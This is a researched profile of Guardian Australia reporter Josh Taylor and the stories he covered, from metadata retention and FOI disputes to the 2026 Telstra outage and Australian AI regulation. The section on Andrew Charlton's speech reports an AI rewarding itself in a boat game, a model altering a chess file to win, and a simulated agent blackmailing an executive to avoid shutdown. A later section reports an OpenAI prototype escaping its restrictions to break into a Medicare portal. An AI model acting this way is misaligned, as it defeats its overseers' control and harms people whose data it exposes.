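# Josh Taylor of Guardian Australia: career and technology reporting

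## Who is Josh Taylor, and what did he report on before Guardian Australia?

Josh Taylor is a technology reporter at Guardian Australia who works from Melbourne. In May 2025, his biography on the social network Bluesky listed his subjects as technology, information security, freedom of information, politics and the media. He previously wrote for ZDNet Australia, a technology news site, and Crikey, an online news and commentary publication. His known work for those outlets covers copyright, surveillance law and government secrecy. AI regulation became a recurring subject only later.

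Guardian Australia is the Australian online edition of the British newspaper the Guardian. It launched in May 2013, has no print edition or paywall, and gets its revenue from advertising and readers' payments.

A freedom of information (FOI) request is a legal request for documents that a government body holds. A 1982 federal act sets the rules in Australia. An agency can charge for the work, and it can refuse a request or black out parts of what it releases. An applicant who disagrees can ask the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) for a review. When Taylor was at ZDNet and Crikey, an applicant could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Taylor went through nearly all of these stages in one case, over the phone records of Australia's Attorney-General.

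### ZDNet Australia

It is unclear when Taylor joined ZDNet, but he was writing for it by April 2012, when the High Court of Australia ruled on an internet piracy case. Taylor reported in *iiNet defeats AFACT in High Court case* that 34 film studios had sued the internet provider iiNet in November 2008, alleging that it had authorised its customers to infringe the copyright in 86 titles by sharing them over the file-sharing system BitTorrent. The studios' anti-piracy body, AFACT, had used the firm Dtecnet to find people sharing the films, traced their connections to iiNet and sent the company thousands of notices. AFACT argued that iiNet had authorised the copying by ignoring the notices.

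All five judges sided with iiNet. They held that the company had no technical power to stop its customers from using BitTorrent and could only end their contracts, and that AFACT's notices did not give it reasonable grounds to threaten that. Taylor also recapped the lower court rulings, in which one appeal judge had suggested that a provider might be liable if it ignored "unequivocal and cogent" evidence of copying. He reported that the Attorney-General's Department had been holding secret meetings between providers and copyright holders while the High Court deliberated. The internet industry had proposed its own scheme, but copyright holders objected to paying providers to investigate piracy.

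That article mentions the national broadband network, the government's project to rebuild the country's internet infrastructure, only in a remark by AFACT's managing director. No article on the network under Taylor's byline has been found.

The iiNet case was about how far internet providers are responsible for what their customers do. Two years later, the government raised the related question of whether providers should keep records on all their customers for the police. In early August 2014, Prime Minister Tony Abbott and Attorney-General George Brandis both struggled in television interviews to explain the "metadata" those records would contain.

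Taylor requested the Attorney-General's own metadata, according to Delimiter, an Australian technology news site. ZDNet's account, which Efstathiadis (2014) reposted on a blog, says the request covered all of Brandis's telecommunications metadata from 7 September 2013 to 29 July 2014, under whatever definition of metadata the government was using. The department first sought more than AU$600 to consider the request and later cut the charge to AU$14. It released a Telstra phone bill with almost all the data blacked out. In a first-person article for Crikey in May 2016, the applicant wrote that the request was meant to find out what the government thought metadata was and whom the Attorney-General spoke to for work.

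### The data retention law

Metadata is information about a communication, such as who, when, where and for how long, but not its content. Australian law does not define it directly. Murphy and Biddington (2015) explained in *Bills Digest no. 89 2014–15*, a briefing for members of parliament, that the existing interception act defined it only as whatever remains after removing the "contents or substance" of a communication. This is easy to apply to a phone call, where the conversation is content and the two numbers and the length of the call are metadata. Email is harder because a message generates headers whose status is unclear. On the web, the distinction almost disappears because a page's address often reveals what the page is about.

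The government introduced its bill on 30 October 2014 and parliament passed it on 26 March 2015. The duties began that October and, according to the University of Wollongong's *The Government and metadata*, came into full effect in 2017. Three legal scholars in Brisbane, Suzor, Pappalardo and McIntosh (2017), in *The passage of Australia’s data retention regime*, set out what companies must keep for two years:

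- the customer's identity, address, billing and account details;
- the source, destination, time and duration of each communication;
- its type, such as a voice call, text message or email, and the type of service that carried it;
- the location of the equipment at the start and end of the communication, which for a mobile phone means the cell towers it connected to and not its GPS position.

Companies do not have to keep the content of messages or a record of the websites that customers visit. They also do not have to keep anything about services that somebody else runs over their network. A provider therefore does not have to record whom its customers email through Google, but it must log the addresses they write to if it runs the email service itself. The minister can change the list of data that companies must keep by declaration, for up to 40 sitting days of parliament at a time.

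Twenty-two agencies could see the records without a warrant, including the federal and state police, the domestic intelligence agency ASIO and the border force. That was fewer than the 83 agencies that had requested metadata in the financial year before the law took effect, when they made 371,831 requests. Agencies needed a warrant only for journalists' metadata.

Parliament's human rights committee doubted that the scheme was necessary. Since 2012, agencies had been able to make a company preserve data on specified people, and Suzor and colleagues argue that the government never explained why this was not enough. The committee also wanted agencies to get a warrant for every request and to access data only for serious crimes. Brandis answered that warrants take considerable time to prepare and that evidence can disappear in the meantime. This is a fair point about urgent cases, but a much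 weaker one about the minor offences and regulatory fines for which agencies could also use the data.

Critics also had a recent precedent. In April 2014 the European Court of Justice had found a similar European directive incompatible with the right to privacy, because it covered everyone regardless of suspicion, set no objective limits on access, required no prior approval by a court or independent body, and protected the stored data poorly. Suzor and colleagues find all of these faults in the Australian act. But Australia has no constitutional right to privacy, so its courts could not apply the same test, and the objection could succeed only in parliament.

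Telstra, the country's largest telephone company, told a parliamentary inquiry that hackers would target the new system because it would hold in one place data they would otherwise have to gather from many. The bill sought to address this by requiring encryption and bringing the stored data under the Privacy Act, but Murphy and Biddington thought security would remain a concern. They also cited research showing that metadata can reveal a person's medical conditions, political views and friendships, but added that agencies were likely to link someone's calls in this way only if that person was under investigation.

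### How the press covered the bill

These objections were public from the start but had little effect. To find out why, Suzor and colleagues collected 1,689 news articles and opinion pieces that mentioned "data retention" or "metadata" in Australian outlets between 1 August 2014 and the passage of the bill, and coded them by speaker and theme. Government politicians, police and intelligence officials dominated throughout. Civil society groups and independent-minded senators from the smaller parties together appeared roughly half as often. They did better in the technology and independent press, where a small group of journalists kept asking exactly what the scheme would cover.

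According to the scholars, the bill's complexity first hurt the government and then helped it. After the botched interviews, commentators demanded a clear definition of the data. The government treated web browsing history as the main privacy worry, and could then truthfully reply in one sentence that the bill excluded it. Most of the mainstream press did not pursue the harder question of why the police needed no warrant.

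The mood changed in December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a Sydney café, and again after the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris in January 2015. A few technology writers pointed out that the authorities already knew of the attackers and could have watched them under existing law, but larger outlets did not take this up. By 12 February 2015, the Labor opposition had reportedly concluded that fighting the bill would only help Abbott, who was struggling to keep his job. Journalists won one concession, a warrant requirement for access to their own metadata, after the threat to their sources became a big story in the last weeks of the debate. Lawyers asked too late for similar protection for their clients and did not get it.

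The study is good evidence of whom the press quoted but weaker evidence of why the bill passed, because Labor had supported data retention in 2012 and might well have voted for the bill even under closer scrutiny. Suzor and colleagues are also open critics of the law. They describe the sceptical technology reporters as a group, so their finding fits the kind of outlet Taylor worked for but doesn't measure his own part in the debate.

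### Crikey

Crikey's *The sliding doors of Aussie tech reporting*, a short item about reporters leaving the technology beat, describes Taylor as a former ZDNet journalist whom Crikey had "lured away from writing about tech". He was soon covering technology again, if he ever stopped. The item is undated, but it mentions Twitter's Moments feature as new, which suggests 2015.

On 18 January 2016, he reported in Crikey on which agencies wanted to regain access to the metadata system. The scholars' reference list credits the article, *Over 60 agencies apply to snoop into your metadata* (2016), to "Taylor, J.", and Crikey's note of his hiring identifies him as Josh Taylor. The list of applicants came from FOI requests by ZDNet and the privacy campaigner Geordie Guy, and other outlets also reported it. *61 government agencies want access to telco metadata* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) gave the same count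 the next day. The 61 applicants included the tax office, Bankstown City Council, the National Measurement Institute, Greyhound Racing Victoria and the animal welfare charity RSPCA Victoria. The department withheld the names of four state agencies, saying that releasing them would damage relations between the federal government and the states.

Taylor added that the Attorney-General's Department had rejected an application from Australia Post, which wanted to track mobile phones stolen from its shops. The department would not say whether it had rejected any applications, only that it had granted no temporary access. The Attorney-General could grant an agency temporary access, but parliament had to amend the law within 40 sitting days to make it permanent. Suzor and colleagues rely on Taylor's article for the Australia Post rejection, the only one they mention. An editorial in Crikey welcomed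 the rejection and called the applications the "scope creep" that opponents of the law had predicted.

A place on the official list mattered less than the applicants or their critics may have supposed. The Conversation's *Think your metadata is only visible to national security agencies* explained that agencies that had lost direct access in 2015 could still demand the stored data under other state or federal powers, without supervision by the Commonwealth Ombudsman. That probably helps explain why the Human Rights Law Centre's February 2020 statement, *Privacy invasion laws must be scaled back*, counted 87 agencies and more than 350,000 requests. The centre added that police had secretly accessed journalists' metadata at least 78 times. In the same month, iTnews reported that telephone companies were sometimes giving police full web addresses, which the government had promised to exclude.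 In 2023 the government said it would close what iTnews called a long-running metadata loophole.

Meanwhile, the request for Brandis's metadata remained unresolved. Taylor had appealed to the OAIC, arguing that metadata covered far more than a phone bill. Brandis's chief of staff, Paul O'Sullivan, replied that such a broad definition would require his staff to examine devices in several places, consult IT experts and take away the Attorney-General's smartphone, perhaps for a significant period. In May 2016, Crikey published the response that copying the phone's contents would take a few minutes.

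Delimiter's writer, who had once worked in a senator's office, had mixed views on the case. Politicians receive leaks and have sources to protect, and the new law was meant for criminal investigations, so Brandis was not necessarily a hypocrite for refusing. But the writer called much of O'Sullivan's technical argument "preposterous", because government departments already held the records centrally. Either way, the refusal was hard to reconcile with the idea that metadata deserves less protection than content. If experts had to search one minister's records for sensitive material, other people's records presumably contained some too.

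Brandis's office then stopped answering the OAIC, which closed its review after a dispute of about 18 months and suggested applying to the tribunal instead, for a fee of $861. In the last week of June 2016, days before a federal election, Crikey reported that the department had failed to join a telephone hearing on whether the case could wait until after the vote. The timing mattered because officials had argued in earlier cases that they no longer held a former minister's records, and Brandis might soon be a former minister. The same article mentions another request, then seven months old, for immigration department documents on turning back asylum seekers' boats.

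It is unclear how the Brandis case ended. That article is the latest evidence found of Taylor's work at Crikey. It is unconfirmed when he joined Guardian Australia or whether he held another job in between.

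## What does he cover at Guardian Australia, and how does he report it?

At Guardian Australia, Taylor covers telecommunications, privacy, digital policy, AI and general political news. *Josh Taylor*, a machine-made profile on journalist.net, is the fullest available guide to his recent work, listing 37 items under his name from July and August 2026. The profile wrongly places him in the United Kingdom, so its summaries of his articles are less dependable than the headlines and months it lists.

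Fifteen of the 37 items are live blogs, which follow the day's Australian news as it happens. Reporters share this work, so his name on a live blog doesn't show which entries he wrote. Most of the headlines on state politics and criminal cases, which are outside his usual subjects, come from the live blogs.

Eleven items cover the failure of Telstra's mobile network on 8 July 2026. Judging by their headlines, they span most of the forms he works in. They include news reports on the disruption and on what Telstra had known beforehand, an explainer called *How a throwback to 2006 took down Telstra's national phone network*, what appears to be an analysis piece about the dangers of relying on single systems, three live blogs, and an episode of Guardian Australia's podcast *Full Story*.

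### Why Telstra's network failed

The machines in a mobile network must keep the same time. Telstra's machines got the time through the Network Time Protocol, a standard way to pass the time between computers. Engineers call a machine's distance from the original clock its stratum. An atomic or GPS clock is stratum 0, a server that gets its time directly from one is stratum 1, and so on. Other things being equal, machines use the source with the lowest stratum.

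Technology Audit Partners' *Findings Report on the July 8th Telstra Outage* (2026), an external review that Telstra commissioned, traces the failure back to 2020. Until then, the time had come down a strict hierarchy from the National Measurement Institute, through two servers in Sydney and Melbourne, to three more in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. When Telstra replaced the ageing hardware, it weakened this design in two ways:

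- The new lower-level servers in Sydney and Melbourne could each get the time only from the other city, so they no longer had a spare source.
- Servers could now take the time from any other server they could reach, and not only from the level above. This allowed loops, in which two sources that looked independent were really copying each other.

In October 2025, the Melbourne server was losing its connection to Sydney several times a day. Engineers worked around this by switching on its internal GPS card and using that as the time source. This raised Melbourne to stratum 1, the same level as the National Measurement Institute, and made it a preferred source for other machines. Telstra did not properly document the change or open a ticket to find out why the connection kept failing.

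The GPS card had a known flaw. GPS satellites broadcast the week as a 10-bit number, which runs from 0 to 1,023 and returns to zero every 19.7 years, most recently in April 2019. The receiver must add the right multiple of 1,024 to get the real date. After a restart, a card without the manufacturer's update could add the wrong multiple and produce a date 1,024 weeks in the past.

Telstra had logged the problem in September 2022 and received a reminder in January 2026, according to Information Age's *Telstra ignored bug before 8.8 million user outage*. Telstra's chief executive, Vicki Brady, told senators that staff had considered the update but that it affected a feature the company was not using. That was reasonable in 2022, but by January 2026 Melbourne had been relying on the card for about three months.

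At 2:50am on 8 July, technicians restarted the Melbourne server after replacing its chassis to fix a power fault. The card reset to November 2006, and the server began sending out that date. The same work had switched off Melbourne's higher-level time server. The wrong date spread through the loops until most available sources gave it, and then equipment across the mobile network accepted it too.

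The trade newsletter CommsDay, reprinted in TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026), reported that authentication certificates then became invalid and devices failed to register on the network. A certificate is a digital credential that one machine uses to prove its identity to another, and it is valid only between its start and expiry dates. A machine whose clock reads 2006 rejects a certificate issued in 2025 because the start date appears to be in the future.

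Technology Audit Partners described two other effects and did not mention certificates. At about 4am, the systems that manage phones' connections to the network began to reset. This cut off some customers, and the remaining systems could not handle everyone trying to reconnect. A signalling controller also wrote the wrong date into its records for about 30,000 blocks of internet addresses. The network then refused devices that used those addresses, even when it had capacity for them.

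At its peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions on the mobile network. Information Age reported that it affected 8.8 million customers. The outage also disrupted wireless payments and halted trains, according to techpartner.news' *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony* (2026).

Telstra detected a problem at 4:20am but did not isolate the Melbourne server until 7:11am. The time servers' alarms did not appear in Telstra's standard monitoring tools, and support staff could not find information about that night's maintenance. The two main engineers on the maintenance were by then on a mandatory rest break. Most calls and data services were working again by 10am. Telstra had dealt with the original fault by 4pm but did not clear the remaining problems until 11 July.

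In *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*, Brady said the maintenance team had followed the correct procedures. Telstra had put the job in its highest risk category, but the external review found that the written procedure was itself inadequate, that nobody had checked beforehand which equipment and software were in place, and that nobody had tested afterwards whether the server was giving the right time.

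### Emergency calls and the inquiries

Telstra's early test calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, succeeded. Late that afternoon it identified a second fault, which came from the same software configuration but needed a separate fix. Some people who called Triple Zero got an error message, and their phones might then try another company's network. CommsDay reported that welfare checks, which Telstra starts automatically after a failed emergency call, had been rising since about 6:30am. Telstra fixed the fault at 10:38am the next day.

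Over the whole outage, 59,321 emergency calls connected and 611 failed, according to figures that Telstra revised in September. Telstra's *Our mobile network outage has been resolved* gives the results of the 611 welfare checks:

- 338 people said they did not need help.
- 102 said that emergency services had already arrived or that someone had contacted them.
- 23 needed a referral to an emergency service.
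- 148 did not respond, and Telstra referred them to the police.

Telstra said it knew of no life-threatening outcomes.

Brady also said that "camp-on", which lets a phone make an emergency call over a rival network when its own is unavailable, had worked as expected. The evidence for this is mixed. Telstra customers made about 3,200 more emergency calls than usual over the Optus and TPG networks, but of the 604 failed calls Telstra had counted by July, only 172 later connected through a rival network.

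Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage* lists four investigations:

- a Senate inquiry;
- one by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates telephone companies;
- one by the Triple Zero Custodian, which oversees the emergency call system;
- Telstra's own.

The Senate inquiry was already under way. The Senate had set it up in October 2025 following an Optus outage in which several people died after being unable to reach Triple Zero (Environment and Communications References Committee, *Triple Zero service outage*, 2025).

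At the Senate hearing on 17 July, the committee's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, questioned whether Technology Audit Partners would be independent enough, since its findings would go to Telstra's board through Brady. The firm's report was nonetheless blunt about Telstra's lack of expertise, records and clear responsibility for its time servers. Brady had told senators that Telstra needed to establish who authorised the October 2025 change, but the report does not name them.

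The committee's final report, published in September 2026, covered eight failures since 2018 and made 11 recommendations. According to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026), the main one was to create a public body to answer emergency calls and pass them on, a job Telstra and its predecessor had done since 1961. The committee also called for customers to have access to a rival's network whenever their own was down, reliability standards backed by penalties, and automatic compensation.

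The committee also criticised ACMA for slow reporting, weak powers to gather information and a lack of openness about its investigations, and recommended an independent inquiry into the regulator's role. It is unclear what ACMA's own investigation of the Telstra outage found.

### Privacy and digital policy

Taylor's earlier privacy reporting was mostly about government access to people's records. In August 2026 he was writing about members of the public using camera glasses to surveil each other. One headline reported that the discount chain Kmart had sold out of a cheap rival to Meta's camera glasses, amid warnings of a "privacy nightmare". Another was about a man secretly photographed by a wearer. A live blog under his name led with the attorney-general's warning that some users' "harmful conduct" put women and children at risk. According to the summaries in the *Josh Taylor* profile,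 the attorney-general had asked the privacy commissioner to examine these risks. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, was monitoring the technology and had said that privacy obligations and other laws might apply.

His digital policy reporting includes a July 2026 article about age checks on pornography websites. According to its headline, the online safety regulator, eSafety, would investigate the use of virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the checks. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country, so a website that checks only Australian visitors may not detect that the user is in Australia.

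Since December 2025, Australia has also banned social media accounts for children under 16 and made the platforms responsible for keeping them off. None of the 37 headlines in the *Josh Taylor* profile is about the ban, so there is little record of how he has covered it. The other technology headlines are mostly about AI, including AI scribes, data centres and AI companies.

### Freedom of information

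A headline rarely reveals that a story came from an FOI request. One likely example from July 2026 was about a replica gun that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, gave to his Australian counterpart, and which was destroyed within months. The evidence of the requests themselves is better, though not conclusive. Sparke Helmore Lawyers (2025), in *Key statistics from the FOI financial year that was 2024/2025*, listed the OAIC's decisions in disputes over FOI requests. Three of them, all from the summer of 2024 in the northern hemisphere, name a "Josh Taylor" as the applicant:

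- On 1 July, the OAIC upheld a decision by the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. The department had relied on an exemption for documents whose release could damage Australia's international relations.
- On 30 July, it changed a decision by the office of the Governor-General, the British monarch's representative in Australia. The dispute concerned a section of the FOI act that opens only the office's administrative documents to requests.
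- On 8 August, it overturned a decision by the Department of Health and Aged Care. The sections of the act at issue let an agency refuse a request that would take up too much of its time and staff.

The Josh Taylor on the law firm's list is probably the Guardian reporter, given the reporter's long use of FOI requests and the choice of agencies, but the list doesn't identify him as such and the name is common. The health department case also resembles the reporter's earlier dispute over George Brandis's metadata, in which the Attorney-General's office argued that a search would be too disruptive.

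Applicants often do well when the OAIC decides their case. It overturned the agency's decision in 62.6% of the 254 cases it decided that year and upheld it in 28.7%. These figures don't show how often agencies are wrong overall, because they leave out requests that nobody appealed and disputes that ended without a decision. No Hansard record or parliamentary committee report naming Taylor has been found.

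### Awards

The Lizzies are the annual Australian IT Journalism Awards. Taylor won three in 2014, when he was at ZDNet, and four more between 2021 and 2023, according to the organiser's list, *Past Winners & Livestream*.

| Year | Won | Highly commended |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best Journalist; Best Telecommunications Journalist; Best Columnist | |
| 2021 | Best Consumer Technology Journalist | Telecommunications |
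| 2022 | Best News Journalist | Consumer technology; technology issues |
| 2023 | Best News Journalist; Best Telecommunications Journalist | |
| 2025 | | News; consumer technology; telecommunications |
| 2026 | | Consumer technology |

*Women Love Tech Journalists Were Finalists For Four 2023 Samsung IT Journalism Awards* (Connellan, 2023) confirms both 2023 prizes. Neither source names the winning articles.

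The Guardian won both Best Coverage, a new top prize, and Best Consumer Technology Coverage in 2026, according to the organiser's press release, Influencing's *Top Tech Journalists Honoured at the 2026 Samsung IT Journalism Awards* (2026). The release credits the winning entries to Taylor and the Guardian's senior correspondent Sarah Martin, but does not say what the entries were or who wrote which.

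The list of winners differs from this account. It has no Best Coverage prize, and it names the Guardian as the winner of Best Title and Best News Coverage, and The Age and The Sydney Morning Herald as the winners of Best Consumer Technology Coverage. Best Title and Best Coverage may be two names for the same prize, but that would not explain the difference over consumer technology. Coverage of the Telstra outage cannot have been among the winning entries, because the outage happened three months after the ceremony.

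Influencing, the company that runs the awards, connects journalists with public relations staff and experts. Samsung is the main sponsor. The other sponsors in 2026 included Meta, Cisco, Adobe and Optus, so some of the companies that technology reporters write about also help pay for their prizes. Optus was also a sponsor in 2023, when Taylor won the telecommunications award.

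## How did AI regulation become a recurring subject of his reporting?

Taylor's earliest known AI-related reports are about privacy. On 25 July 2022, he reported that the retail chains Bunnings and Kmart had stopped using facial recognition technology. In March 2023, he and his colleague Nick Evershed reported that an AI-generated voice could fool the "voiceprint" check that the welfare payments service Centrelink and the Australian Taxation Office used to identify callers.

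According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*, a Guardian journalist got into their own Centrelink account using a synthetic copy of their voice and their customer reference number. The entry doesn't name the journalist. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that the voice tool was free and needed only four minutes of audio. The Greens then called on the government to redirect cyber security spending to the problem. A fraudster would still have needed the reference number, but could easily have found four minutes of speech from anyone who had recorded a podcast or given a talk.

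At the time, Australia had no law specifically for AI, only eight voluntary principles from 2019. The government has changed course several times since. The table lists each step alongside the reports known to be Taylor's.

| Date | Step | Who would get new duties | Taylor's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Proposed mandatory guardrails | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Not established |
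| December 2025 | National AI Plan | No one in business; existing laws apply | Not established |
| 7 July 2026 | Andrew Charlton's speech on AI safety | No one | Charlton's warning |
| 15 July 2026 | Anthony Albanese's national framework | Mainly large data centre operators | Calls for a data centre moratorium |
| September 2026 | Disclosure of the Medicare portal breach | No one | Not established |
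| 10 November 2026 | Planned AI safety regulator | AI companies | Not established |

The *Josh Taylor* profile includes only July and August 2026, so the gaps are weak evidence about what he covered. Other Guardian reporters also write about AI policy, so a Guardian article on one of these steps may not be his.

### The guardrails and the National AI Plan

Ed Husic, then the minister for industry and science, proposed the mandatory guardrails in September 2024. They were binding duties for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk situations. Husic, in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, said these organisations would have to:

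- assess the risks, plan how to manage them and test their systems;
- share information about this work and make clear when people are dealing with AI;
- make sure that a person can take over from the AI;
- let people challenge AI decisions that harm them;
- hold people accountable for safety problems.

His main example of high-risk AI was hiring software, which had discriminated by race, gender and age. He also included AI that interacts with children, and thought generative AI was more likely than other kinds to be high-risk, which could have made the category very large.

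Husic left undecided whether the government would amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a standalone AI act. He would not commit to fines or a starting date, and did not directly answer when asked whether the rules would cover overseas companies. In the meantime, businesses could follow a voluntary standard. That seemed unlikely to be enough, since by Husic's own figures about 80% of businesses believed they were using AI responsibly, but less than a third followed best practice. ThePrint reported that he told ABC News companies no longer had a right to regulate themselves.

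Husic left the ministry in May 2025, and in its National AI Plan of December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing laws rather than a standalone act. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) point out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety isn't much more than a single dot point* that the government abandoned the guardrails around the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, though they don't show that one caused the other. The government also scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts.

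The plan did include some specific measures, such as an AI Safety Institute, a government body to test advanced models and advise regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety section, lists reviews of the rules for AI in healthcare and in medical device software. The government also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would have let AI developers train their models on copyrighted works for free.

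### Are existing laws enough?

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, defended the plan's approach at a Sydney conference in July 2026. He argued in *AI Safety Forum* that AI will affect every part of society, so every regulator should deal with it in its own field. The consumer regulator, for example, already knows how businesses mislead customers, and the medicines regulator knows how to judge whether a device is safe. He said this approach would produce "faster rules" and that the government would add new powers and tougher enforcement where necessary.

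Europe's experience gives this argument some support, because it shows that a standalone act does not guarantee quick protections. Matulionyte (2026) writes in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?* that the European Union passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but then weakened some requirements and postponed some deadlines.

Legal researchers Bello y Villarino and Fraser think existing laws have serious gaps. AI systems can act partly on their own, and it is often hard to tell why they did something, which makes it hard to establish who is liable. Australian courts have had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. Regulators would need more money and far better coordination. At least 21 state and federal policies already apply to governments' own use of AI.

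Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had served on the government's temporary expert group, also criticised the decision to drop dedicated laws. Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* reported that he accused the government of letting big technology companies dominate the debate.

The two approaches differ most in what a company must do before anything goes wrong. Job applicants can already complain about discrimination by software, but they first have to suspect it. The guardrails would have required the employer and the developer to check for it themselves. This difference matters less where regulators already check products before sale, as they do with products that count as medical devices.

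### AI scribes

That proviso matters for AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Taylor reported in July 2026 that doctors' rapidly growing use of them had prompted a government privacy warning. According to the summary in *Josh Taylor*, internal documents showed that officials were concerned about data security, the accuracy of the language models and the possible cost to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Patient advocates were hearing more complaints from people who had not properly consented or who felt pressured to accept the software.

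Three regulators were considering stronger safeguards: the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which oversees medical devices; Ahpra, which registers health practitioners; and the privacy commissioner. It was still unclear how the rules applied. A program that only writes up a conversation resembles office software, while one that suggests a diagnosis is much closer to a medical device.

Two Australian researchers, Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), reached a similar view of the regulation in *AI Scribes*. They found evidence that scribes save time and make doctors feel less burdened, and that the notes are often of reasonable quality. But they wrote that the software had largely avoided regulatory requirements, and that nobody yet knew whether patients fared better or worse with it than with other ways of taking notes. Scribes are a good example of the trouble with existing laws, because several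 expert regulators had some responsibility for them, but doctors adopted them widely before any of the regulators had settled the rules.

### Charlton's warning

Taylor also reported on Charlton's speech of 7 July 2026. Part of the speech was about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. Charlton gave three examples:

- In 2016, OpenAI rewarded an AI with points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.
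- A leading model that was losing to a strong chess program altered the file that stored the positions of the pieces, forcing its opponent to resign.
- In a simulation, an AI agent found emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials.

Charlton stressed that researchers had deliberately engineered the blackmail test and that nobody had seen such behaviour outside a simulation. He argued that testing was catching these failures before they reached the real world. This was too optimistic, because an OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June, though the government did not yet know about it.

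The speech placed no new duties on companies and was mainly about the AI Safety Institute, which was already testing advanced models with technical partners. One of its projects, with the research organisation Gradient Institute, was on the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. A false or malicious instruction can pass from one agent to the next, and no single company may be able to see the whole chain. Another project, led by the national science agency, CSIRO, was about how people can oversee very capable systems. Charlton said the AI Safety Institute would work with regulators but would not be one.

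In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) questioned whether the Australian institute's budget of A$29.4 million over four years was enough. That is about A$7 million a year, compared with about A$11 million for Singapore's institute and A$10 million for Canada's. Britain allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review.

Taylor's headline led with a warning that AI models were doing things their creators never intended. The article's summary also mentions agencies working together on AI scribes, but the published text of the speech does not mention scribes. If the summary is right, either Charlton added the point when he spoke or Taylor got it elsewhere, perhaps from his own reporting on scribes.

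### OpenAI in Sydney and the data centre boom

Taylor's reporting on infrastructure also led him to AI. Training and running AI models takes large data centres, which raise some of the same questions as a telephone network, such as who builds them, what they cost the public, and what happens to everyone else when demand is too high.

In July 2026 he wrote about emails in which New South Wales officials welcomed OpenAI's plan to open a Sydney office. According to the summary in *Josh Taylor*, staff joked about Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the government toned down its public statements. The documents also showed how hard the state had tried to attract the company. The article also covered data centres' effect on the electricity grid and modelling of the pollution if many of them ran their backup generators at once, which industry representatives thought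 unlikely.

Another article described a proposed data centre precinct in Plumpton, on Melbourne's north-western edge, that could use up to 2.4 gigawatts of electricity. More than 3,600 people had signed a petition about it. Residents and environmental groups were worried about energy, water, noise and the lack of consultation. The developer, Syncline Energy, said Australia needed a project of this size to have its own AI capability.

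States were competing for this investment while the federal government was divided over how to regulate it. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that some in the governing Labor Party wanted light regulation and legal exemptions to attract the leading AI companies, while others wanted much tighter control. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese stepped in with a speech on 15 July 2026, shortly before the party's national conference.

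Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of national AI standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027. The clearest duties were for large data centres. According to Albanese's announcement, *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), operators would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. The law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that they would also have to limit their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure they needed. In return, the government promised faster approvals. It had set out similar expectations in March 2026, but the new standards would make them legal obligations.

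Lawyers disagreed about how large a change this was. Baker McKenzie called it a course correction that put purpose-built AI regulation back on the agenda. Matulionyte thought the government still preferred soft standards and coordination to binding guardrails, and that Albanese's claim to a world first was overstated given the EU's AI Act. Both views are reasonable, because the standards would be strict for data centres but so far included little for companies that build or use AI models. That gap was the main criticism in Pearls and Irritations' *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*.

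On 20 July the government partly filled the gap with a list of consumer safety priorities. They included a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their products to prevent harm, privacy reform, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies. The government would also review whether consumer law could deal with shops that use surveillance to set prices and with AI agents that buy things for people. None of these measures was law yet. A parliamentary committee on AI, appointed in August, was due to report on 30 November 2026.

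Taylor's article on the speech covered calls from the Greens, environmental groups and community organisations to stop approving new data centres until the rules were in place. New York had just imposed a one-year moratorium. Albanese rejected a pause, arguing that it would cut Australia off from AI's benefits. But legislation was not due until 2027, so companies could start projects before the new duties applied. The case for a temporary pause was therefore partly about timing, and people could support one without opposing data centres altogether.

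Taylor also interviewed the writer and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow, who expected an AI investment bubble to burst. According to the summary in *Josh Taylor*, Doctorow pointed to AI companies financing one another, developers building data centres on speculation, and difficulties at OpenAI and Anthropic. He urged governments to stop investing, wait for the crash, and then use the leftover hardware and expertise to build open-source tools. He also thought stronger labour rights would protect creative workers better than copyright reform. He disagreed with Albanese, whose government wanted more investment in data centres and was relying on copyright to protect artists.

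### The Medicare breach and the planned regulator

In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model bypassed its restrictions during training and broke into part of a Medicare statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It emailed a general address that staff checked only once a day, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported. Albanese said the direct consequences were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

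The breach changed the debate over existing laws. Nobody had to imagine any more how an AI system might cause trouble without a person telling it to. On 10 November 2026 the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it could impose significant penalties on AI companies that:

- breached mandatory safety and security obligations;
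- refused independent checks of their models;
- failed to report cyber security incidents quickly.

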